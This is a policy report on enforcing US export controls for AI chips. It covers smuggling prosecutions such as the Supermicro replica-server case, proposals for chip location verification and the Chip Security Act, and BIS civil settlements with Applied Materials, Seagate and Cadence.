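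The Treasury Department already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the government collects in large money laundering and sanctions cases. An export control case can count toward an award if it is related to one of those cases, but a tip about chip smuggling alone may earn nothing. H.R. 6322, the bill a House committee approved in April 2026, would create rewards specifically for export control cases.

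A reward could matter most to people with little stake in the scheme, such as a warehouse manager or a freight company's clerk. They may see the evidence early, but they risk their jobs by reporting it. A reward paid as a share of the penalty is worth less if the offender is a shell company with an empty bank account, unless it also includes a share of seized goods. Rewards would also bring in more weak or malicious tips, and BIS agents already carry more cases than FBI agents do.

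### Janford Realtor and the Tampa case

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over exports through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. The Department of Justice said the company had never taken part in a real estate transaction, despite its name. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used it to buy Nvidia chips from an electronics company in Alabama and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

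The mismatch between the company's name and its cargo was visible in ordinary business records. US Attorney Greg Kehoe asked why a Tampa realty company would be sending such chips to Southeast Asia, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. The mismatch alone would not prove a crime, since a company can change its line of business without changing its name, but it gives an analyst good reason to look at the bank records.

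The Department of Justice alleges that those records showed $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The first two exports consisted of 400 A100s. BIS valued the A100s in the Houston case at about $7,800 each. At that price, 400 would cost about $3.1 million, so the transfers could have covered them. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s, and the government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

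### The Thai front-company case

The March 2026 case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English concerns sales that never went through. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers from a California manufacturer for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certification that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million toward the order, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

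The manufacturer became suspicious in January 2024, when English emailed to ask that it include Zheng and Kelly in a discussion of its compliance review. The manufacturer replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the list. The chipmaker then could not verify the final user in Thailand. In April, English allegedly tried again with an order for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, and that sale also failed.

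Since no chips left the country under these orders, the prosecution depends on showing what the three men intended, and their text messages may be unusually direct evidence of that. When Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that described China as "a banned country for distribution", Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because they would attract the US government's attention. A jury could reasonably conclude that both men knew the sales were illegal, as willfulness requires.

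The first sale stalled in early 2024 and the second failed after April of that year, but nobody faced charges until March 2026. The department did not say whether the manufacturer or the chipmaker had reported the orders to BIS. If a supplier refuses a suspicious order but tells nobody, the buyer can take the same story to another supplier.

### Greg Lui and Earthmade Computer

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server reseller near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026).

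As in the other cases, the payments are central. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally transport servers for others rather than buy them, so payments this large suggest the two companies were standing in for another buyer.

Prosecutors also allege that Lui bought 27 servers, priced at about $7.6 million in total, and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. They say another participant in the scheme later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If prosecutors can prove that statement, it would show where the servers actually went. US records usually don't show this, because export filings list only the destination the exporter gave.

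$300 million would buy nearly 1,070 servers at about $281,000 each. Agents arrested Lui almost two years after the last payment prosecutors described, and by then most of the servers were probably beyond recovery. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but prosecutors do not need to prove who the final buyer was to convict him of smuggling.

The table shows the charges and the latest known stage of each case.

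| Case | Goods and value | Route | Charges | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation Gatekeeper | H100s and H200s; at least $160 million exported or attempted | Singapore, Malaysia and Canada | Smuggling, unlawful export activities, conspiracy to violate ECRA | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | ECRA violations, smuggling, money laundering | Four people charged in November 2025 |
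| Thai front companies | Orders for 1,250 servers, 750 of them for about $170 million; neither completed | Thailand | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | One arrest and two surrenders in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | Servers worth more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Lui arrested in October 2026 |

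### Cases that investigators miss

Apart from the guilty pleas by Hsu and his company, everything in the table is an allegation. The values measure different things, so their total is not the value of chips that reached China. The Thai orders produced no exports, while prosecutors allege that Lui's servers arrived.

Prosecuted cases probably differ from those investigators never find. Agents can subpoena an American bank or interview a warehouse manager in New Jersey, but they need foreign help to do the same in Kuala Lumpur. Cases with an American shell company are therefore easier to build than cases in which a foreign reseller buys chips openly and diverts them later. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this network operated inside the United States, where law enforcement is more active. He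 asked how many similar networks existed.

Careless smugglers are also easier to catch. Zheng, for example, reassured Kelly in a text message that nobody could use their conversations as evidence. Smugglers who keep their plans out of writing, or who run a real data center as cover, may never appear in a court document. The charges give an even less complete picture if, as insiders claim, some investigations stalled for political reasons.

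The routes may also be out of date. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares prosecutions and finds Southeast Asian transit points and relabeled goods. One of the prosecutions is the Supermicro case, in which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported a guilty plea in October 2026. The license requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would have given officials a chance to examine the buyers in the Tampa, Thai and Earthmade cases. It would have done less about the New Jersey chips, because an exporter who labels chips as an "adapter" bound for Canada would not apply for a license.

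### Listing an address

A smuggler can set up a new shell company faster than BIS can add the old one to the Entity List. BIS has therefore begun to list some addresses without a company name, starting with eight in Hong Kong in June 2024. It linked these addresses to shell companies that were diverting goods, mainly to Russia. The license requirement applies to any company that uses a listed address, including a newly registered one.

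Address listings work best where many shell companies are registered at the same office. A seller can check an address without knowing who owns the customer. But honest companies may use the same office, and they have to move or persuade their suppliers to apply for licenses. A smuggler can also move, although each move leaves another record for investigators to compare.

The Entity List covers only foreign parties, so BIS could not have used it against the co-working space in Colorado, even though that address connected several suspicious shipments.

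### The Affiliates Rule

Under the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they own half or more of it. A seller has to count shares held directly and through other companies, and add together the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a reseller and another owns 25%, their combined share is 55%, so the reseller is restricted. If a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner but cannot find out how large the share is, it has to resolve the question or apply for a license.

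As of early December 2026, the rule was still suspended. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will apply after January 10, 2027.

The rule would make it harder for a listed company to buy through an openly owned subsidiary. Sellers would also have to research who owns their customers, which is slow and expensive in countries with poor company records. BIS would no longer have to find and list every subsidiary itself.

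Hidden ownership would remain a problem. On paper, one person owned all of Fortune Global. The Wire China linked the company to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, through an email address in Fortune Global's website registration and a supplier's regulatory filings, but found no shareholding between the two. Even if BIS had put Shengda on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule had been in force, a seller that checked Fortune Global's registered owner would have found no reason to stop the sale.

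## The Supermicro case and what a site visit can miss

The buyer in the Supermicro case had executives, a rented warehouse and thousands of boxes to show visitors. Prosecutors allege that the boxes held replica servers and that the real ones had already gone to China.

The case is *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun*, number 1:26-cr-00100-ER in the federal court in Manhattan. Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on March 17, 2026, and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

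### The alleged scheme

Supermicro, based in San Jose, California, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and was a board member and a senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes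 for shipment to China without a license.

Supermicro's compliance team was responsible for making sure sales followed export law. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave it false records that named Company-1 as the final user. If so, the people trying to mislead the team included its own colleagues, who presumably knew what it would ask for.

Company-1's purchases from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion. News reports often give that figure as the value of the diverted servers, but the Justice Department valued only those diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China. Prosecutors say the whole scheme sent "massive quantities" there but give no total. If they are right, the total is between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

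Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. As soon as the case became public, the company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, The Washington Times (2026) reported. It has since cut ties with Liaw and Chang too.

### What the inspectors saw

Supermicro's compliance team visited its customer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. That count came from the company's own audit, not a government inspection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had staged "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, for the visit and that one auditor was away, lodging with a buyer in the region. At the roughly $281,000 per server that prosecutors cite in the Earthmade case, 2,107 real servers would have cost about $590 million. That is close to the $510 million allegedly diverted that spring, although prices vary too much for an exact comparison.

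The Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases four months later. Surveillance video from December 18, the day before the visit, allegedly shows Sun and another broker unboxing replicas and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. They then packed the replicas into Supermicro boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and made false statements to the Commerce officer. The Justice Department described the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but did not say what the officer concluded.

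A post-shipment verification is supposed to account for the goods, but a labeled machine is weak evidence that they are there. The officer can match its serial number to the exporter's papers, but someone can remove the sticker with a hair dryer and put it on another machine. The officer also can't tell from the outside whether a server contains eight $30,000 chips or none. A visual check can therefore miss absent goods even if it covers all 2,107 units.

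The alleged smugglers also had an easier task because the servers were supposed to be in storage. Servers in a working data center are hot and loud, use a lot of electricity and have customers, all of which would be expensive to fake. An officer wouldn't expect any of these signs from boxed servers. But the officer could treat the storage itself as a red flag, because AI servers lose value quickly and few buyers would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth unused for months.

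### Pleas and trial dates

AsiaOne reported that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and pleaded guilty to a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to November 12, possibly because it became public then. The agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His plea strongly supports the account of the staged inspection, in which he was the central figure, but is weaker evidence about what Liaw knew.

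Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was originally due in November 2026. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which might matter to the defense, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Grand juries subpoena witnesses as well as suspects, so this does not show that prosecutors plan to charge the company. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that Liaw was due in court on May 3, 2027, which is probably the new trial date.

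That date could move again. On December 8 prosecutors announced new charges in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). A superseding indictment replaces the earlier one and can add defendants. This one added Shuwei Shao, who owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that prosecutors allege he was working on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. As of the next day, neither Supermicro nor Nvidia had been charged, according to Ehsan's *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (2026).

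| Defendant | Alleged role | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liaw | Directed Company-1's orders | Pleaded not guilty to the March charges; due in court May 3, 2027 |
| Chang | Directed Company-1's orders with Liaw | At large in Taiwan |
| Sun | Arranged deals and staged the replicas | Pleaded guilty; under home detention until sentencing on September 8, 2027 |
| Shao | Conspired to divert servers on behalf of Megaspeed | Added to the case on December 8, 2026 |

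### Turning on a sample of machines

Switching on one machine would have exposed a non-working replica. A more careful smuggler might build a replica that lights up and displays a plausible model name, so querying the chips inside is a better test. Nvidia's recent data-center chips contain a secret cryptographic key. The officer's laptop sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the laptop checks the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. A replica cannot produce the signature because it lacks the key. Engineers call this process attestation, and Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that current chips can do it.

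The officer would first have to disconnect the machine from any network, so that a replica could not forward the question to a real chip in Shenzhen and return its answer. The officer would also need a list of the chips that Supermicro had installed in each server. Without that list, a buyer could pass the check with a few genuine servers bought for the inspection.

Testing 2,107 servers in one visit would be impractical, but a random sample would do most of the work. If a share *f* of the machines are fake and the officer tests *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one fake is about

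1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If every machine is a replica, one test is enough. If a tenth are replicas, testing 20 machines gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the smuggler has replaced only 2%, or about 42 servers, the chance falls to 33%. Sampling would work well against wholesale diversion of the kind alleged here, but much less well against a buyer who sells off a few servers at a time. The officer has to pick the machines, because a dishonest buyer would offer the working ones.

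Power is the main practical problem. An eight-chip server can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, more than an ordinary warehouse socket can supply. It needs less to start up and answer a query, but an officer might still have to take the sample to a data center.

### Visits without notice

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that inspections should be random or made at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. Otherwise the buyer has time to move anything incriminating.

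The alleged events of December 18 fit this argument, because Sun and the other broker changed the stickers the day before the visit. But the replicas had been available since August at the latest, so a surprise visit might still have found a warehouse full of convincing replicas. The officer would then have had to notice that the serial numbers were wrong.

Surprise visits are also hard to arrange abroad, because BIS needs the host government's consent. But a manufacturer can make short-notice access a term of sale, and for the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule, BIS could also make such access a condition of the export license. Video inspections would save officers the trip, but Avellar warns that they are easier to stage than physical visits and that a buyer could use AI to fake the video.

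### How location verification works

Even a perfect inspection shows only where a server is on the day of the visit. Location verification would let officials or manufacturers check where chips are between visits. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

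maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × response time in milliseconds.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the server is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. If the chip answers in 8 milliseconds, it is within 800 kilometers. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. (Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, an 8-millisecond answer would put the chip within 1,200 kilometers.)

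A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. The landmark therefore repeats the test and uses the fastest answer. A smuggler can only add delay, so a chip can appear farther from the landmark than it is, but not closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that this would make the method harder to fool than GPS. The method is much less precise than GPS, but precise enough to tell Malaysia from China.

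The test can run as software on existing chips, since they already have the keys. Manufacturers could instead build it into the hardware of future chips, which would take longer but make the test harder for an owner to remove.

Either version can fail if a smuggler extracts the key from a chip. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Even without fingerprinting, stealing keys from thousands of chips would be much more work than moving thousands of stickers.

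The larger problem in a case like Supermicro's is that a chip can respond only when it is on and connected. Avellar notes that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and Company-1 claimed to be storing its servers. The method would have told officials something only if the rules had required each chip to make contact by a set deadline after delivery. With a three-month deadline, for example, servers diverted in early May 2025 would have been overdue by early August, about when Supermicro's auditors were counting replicas.

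When a chip misses a check, someone has to find out why. If 2% of 100,000 chips missed a check each month because of repairs, storage or network faults, there would be 2,000 chips to explain every month, perhaps at a few dozen sites. BIS has struggled to follow up even its end-use checks.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends using timed messages to produce leads and physical inspections to investigate them. It finds this combination more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having buyers mail in chips for examination. But it concludes that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

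### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that does part of this. Fleet Intelligence, a free service introduced in 2025, lets data-center operators see where their chips are, monitor their condition and confirm cryptographically that they are genuine. It covers more than 100,000 chips.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out computing power on AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, writes that Nvidia "plans" to introduce the requirement, so it may not yet apply to anyone. The tool's records feed into BIS audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

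The announcement was part of a wider compliance program. Nvidia said it would apply BIS's new remote access rules worldwide and continue its own visits to customers' sites. It also created a team to test the security risks of products and customers, and the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls, and it made the change as Congress was about to question its chief executive.

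The requirement would probably make it harder for an established cloud company to sell off chips unnoticed, because Nvidia could refuse to supply the company again. It would do less to stop a buyer like Company-1, because the announcement concerned neoclouds, and a reseller or a company buying servers for its own use would apparently not have to install the tool.

The tool's value as evidence also depends on how it determines location. If it relies on a server's internet address, a smuggler can disguise that address by routing traffic through another country. A location estimated from the server's response time is much harder to fake. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result, a kind of conflict that CSET's proposal for an independent operator is meant to avoid.

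### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some form of tracking into a legal requirement. Members of both parties introduced the House bill in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) recounts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.
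- Within the same year, it must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.
- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms, and it then has up to two more years in which it may require them.

The original bill set 180 days for the first two steps. If Congress enacted the March version in December 2026, basic mechanisms could come as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as about the end of 2030, although the department could act sooner.

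A chip security mechanism does not have to be part of the chip, despite its name. The March version also allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and the Commerce Department would decide which methods to require. If the department accepted audits that only count and photograph servers, an exporter could comply using the method that the Supermicro defendants allegedly defeated in August 2025.

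The bill is now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that he gave it on December 3. Leaders of the House and Senate negotiations published the text on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. Exporters have no duty under the bill until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The March deadlines may have changed in the negotiations.

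### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to questions about his account. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It also objects to the industry's demand for validation at global scale before any requirement takes effect, arguing that nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

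The industry has a stronger case that the system is untested than that it may be infeasible. A prototype has shown that the timing works on cooperative machines, but not how often the system would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips, or how well it would resist tampering by a Chinese buyer with engineers and time. CSET's proposal to let companies try different methods before BIS chooses one would help answer both questions.

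Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different criticism, that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, and location verification would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a permitted country, which is a matter for the November 2026 remote access rule. But confirming that a server has not left Singapore would still address the kind of diversion alleged in the Supermicro case.

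Critics also worry about security, because software that answers outside messages gives hackers something new to attack. Foreign buyers may also suspect that it contains a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 draft prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The timing test only needs a chip to sign a number, so it does not require a way to shut the chip down, but a buyer in Jakarta would have to trust that the software does only that. Nvidia has made the Fleet Intelligence software open source, which gives outsiders a chance to check what it does.

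A timed response reveals roughly how far away a chip is, but nothing about the work it is doing. Supporters add that AI chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use. The records around the test are more sensitive, because the March version would let the Commerce Department keep a list of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That list would be valuable to investigators, foreign spies and competitors.

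CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", and expects it to be cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. Some of the burden will fall on honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance, but he was willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approved. The CAIS Action Fund similarly argues that BIS could approve more exports across the industry if it could verify where the chips went. The March provisions that Rehman quotes would not oblige BIS to approve more.

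## Civil settlements with chip and chip-equipment companies

BIS has imposed its largest penalties on established suppliers rather than smugglers. A company with customers, assets and a reputation to protect usually settles, and BIS then publishes the charges, the terms and the company's admission. These documents often quote internal emails, which can show how the supplier came to break the rules.

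### From charging letter to order

When investigators have enough evidence, BIS sends the company a proposed charging letter listing the violations it is ready to charge. No formal case has begun yet, which gives the two sides time to negotiate. If they settle, they sign an agreement and the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement issues an order. Although no judge has heard any evidence, the order has the same force as a decision after a full hearing.

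A small case involving Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, shows the procedure. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, Exyte's Chinese affiliate arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 parts to a Beijing subsidiary of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. The parts were mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters, worth $2.85 million in total. They were too ordinary to appear on BIS's list of controlled items, but the subsidiary was on the Entity List, so it could not receive anything subject to the EAR without a license. Exyte's staff knew who the customer was but did not realize that US law applied to a delivery between two Chinese companies.

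Exyte investigated, reported the transactions to BIS and admitted the conduct described in the charging letter. It agreed to pay $1.5 million within 75 days and gave up its rights to a hearing, a refund and an appeal to the courts. In return, BIS promised not to bring another civil case over the same transactions, but that promise did not bind the Justice Department. If the Assistant Secretary had rejected the deal, neither side could have used the agreement as evidence, which made it safer for Exyte to sign an admission.

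BIS did not publish its calculation. The fine was slightly more than half the value of the parts, and half that value is the highest base penalty for a self-disclosed case that is not egregious. BIS therefore either raised the base penalty slightly or started from a different one.

### Applied Materials and the "is informed" letter

The February 2026 settlement with Applied Materials, a California company that makes equipment for chip factories, was more than 150 times larger. It concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines of various kinds from Applied for about $1.4 billion. Most of the machines needed no license.

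On September 25, 2020, BIS sent Applied an "is informed" letter, a written notice that a particular company needs a license for particular transactions. The reason in this case was an unacceptable risk that the goods would end up in military use in China. BIS can send such a letter quickly because it does not have to amend the EAR first. But the letter binds only the company that receives it, and a competitor without one may be free to keep selling. On December 18, BIS extended the license requirement to other sellers by adding SMIC to the Entity List.

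Applied had begun preparing for restrictions that spring. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes a "dual-build" process that moved part of the work from Gloucester, Massachusetts, to South Korea:

1. After SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the main sections of the machine.
2. Applied shipped those sections to its Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the remaining parts.
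3. Workers in South Korea finished and tested the equipment.
4. The subsidiary sent it to SMIC in China, where the machine also received an enclosure and an automation unit from Singapore.

For some models, one section was only stored in South Korea before going to China. Applied created this process for SMIC alone and kept shipping implanters to every other customer directly from Gloucester. Between March 2021 and June 2022, it sent SMIC the equipment for 54 machines this way without a license for any of them.

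### The theory BIS rejected

Applied's trade compliance staff believed that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. Customs law uses that test to decide a product's country of origin. The staff gave heavy weight to the hours of labor in South Korea. They wrote a checklist, and when a shipment to SMIC met it, they manually overrode the block in the company's export software.

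The theory mattered because of the EAR's "de minimis" rule. A foreign-made product is usually outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of it, and Applied thought its implanters met that condition.

BIS replied that there was no foreign-made product to measure. An item of US origin remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes, and the term "substantial transformation" does not appear in those rules. In BIS's view, equipment whose production begins in the United States does not become foreign-made when it is assembled and tested abroad if little or nothing is added from elsewhere. Applied's position was weak on this point because even the foreign-made parts had typically passed through Gloucester on their way to South Korea.

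### What the emails prove

BIS drew much of its account from Applied's records. The day after the "is informed" letter arrived, a managing director told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. In January 2021, while license applications were still pending, a managing director warned that competitors were offering SMIC immediate delivery. Applied stood to lose $112 million to $150 million in annual revenue if SMIC bought its implanters elsewhere, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business.

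These records are good evidence of motive and show that senior managers knew a direct shipment needed a license. They are weaker evidence that anyone knew the Korean route was illegal, since Applied was openly applying for licenses to send the same kind of equipment from Gloucester.

Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) refers to "evidence of active evasion". In the order, however, BIS repeatedly called the company's theory a misunderstanding, and it did not charge Applied with evasion or with acting with knowledge of a violation. Applied may have negotiated this wording, because a company facing a criminal inquiry has every reason to bargain over how BIS describes its state of mind. McBride and Dibble (2026), in *$253M Settlement Raises the Bar on Re-Exports*, argue that records of deliberate planning around a license requirement can increase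 a penalty even without classic willfulness.

Applied had disclosed receiving grand jury subpoenas. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, closed their inquiries without action, according to Arnold & Porter.

### How the penalty reached $252.5 million

BIS charged 54 completed shipments, worth $118,450,150 together, and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each:

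$118,450,150 + (2 × $3,900,000) = $126,250,150

2 × $126,250,150 = $252,500,300

The completed shipments averaged about $2.2 million, far above the point at which twice a shipment's value exceeds the fixed maximum penalty. BIS counted the two attempted shipments at full value.

The company's penalty was the maximum allowed. Its settlement agreement does not mention a self-disclosure, whereas Exyte's does. With a self-disclosure, the penalty calculation would have started at no more than half the maximum. BIS (2026) called the penalty the second-highest it had ever imposed, a ranking that appears to leave out the $1 billion ZTE paid in 2018.

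Applied had 30 days to pay. It must also complete two internal audits of its equipment exports to China, covering 2026 and 2027, and give BIS the results and supporting material. The audits are a useful check, but the company is reviewing itself. Applied waived any defense based on the five-year time limit, which mattered because the earlier attempted shipment was in November 2020.

The order includes a three-year denial of export privileges, which BIS suspended but can activate if Applied pays late or misses an audit deadline. The order does not list a new export violation as a trigger, so BIS would normally have to bring a new case over one. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for Applied.

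### Seagate's hard drives for Huawei

Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million to settle a case over drives it sold to Huawei. The drives were made abroad, but in August 2020 BIS had made certain foreign-made goods for Huawei subject to a foreign direct product rule. To apply the rule, Seagate had to consider the origins of the machines that made a drive as well as the drive's contents.

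Seagate announced in September 2020 that it would keep selling hard drives to Huawei, although the only two other makers of comparable drives stopped. BIS (2023) alleged that Seagate supplied about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, in 429 violations over 13 months. Seagate also extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit, which let Huawei buy more drives than it otherwise could have. Seagate admitted the conduct, accepted several years of audits and received a five-year suspended denial order.

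Twice the transaction value would have been about $2.2 billion, and Seagate's $300 million fine was less than 14% of that. BIS justified the fine by estimating that it was more than double Seagate's profit from the sales. Techyes, a technology news site, reported that Seagate would pay $15 million a quarter over five years, starting in October 2023. At an interest rate of 5%, those installments were worth only about $260 million when BIS announced the settlement.

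### Cadence and its customer's other name

Cadence's customer was the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that BIS put on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American components in supercomputers. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university, which used the name Central South CAD Center. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the subsidiary sold or loaned the center chip-design hardware, software and technology worth $45.3 million in 56 transactions.

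Extensive evidence showed that staff should have recognized the customer. The street address in Cadence's database did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus. The subsidiary invited the center's staff to training events in letters addressed to the university. One of the technicians who installed equipment there described the site as a "military based campus".

There were also warnings outside China. In 2016 the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region wrote that the center made chips for the TianHe supercomputers, which were the reason the university was on the Entity List. In 2020 a credit manager found "literally nothing" about the company in English. A finance executive suggested relying on its payment history instead, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to it. In January 2019 Cadence had asked the customer for a letter confirming that no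 prohibited user was involved, but this was a poor check because the customer was itself using the false name.

Cadence's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020 and stopped sales. The company then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". BIS charged the transfer as a further violation.

The main difference from Applied's case is that Cadence employees, who earned commissions on the sales, hid the real customer from the company's own compliance staff. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes how the head of sales in China told colleagues in 2015 to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the parent company pleaded guilty, rather than its Chinese subsidiary. Under US law, a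 company is generally responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit.

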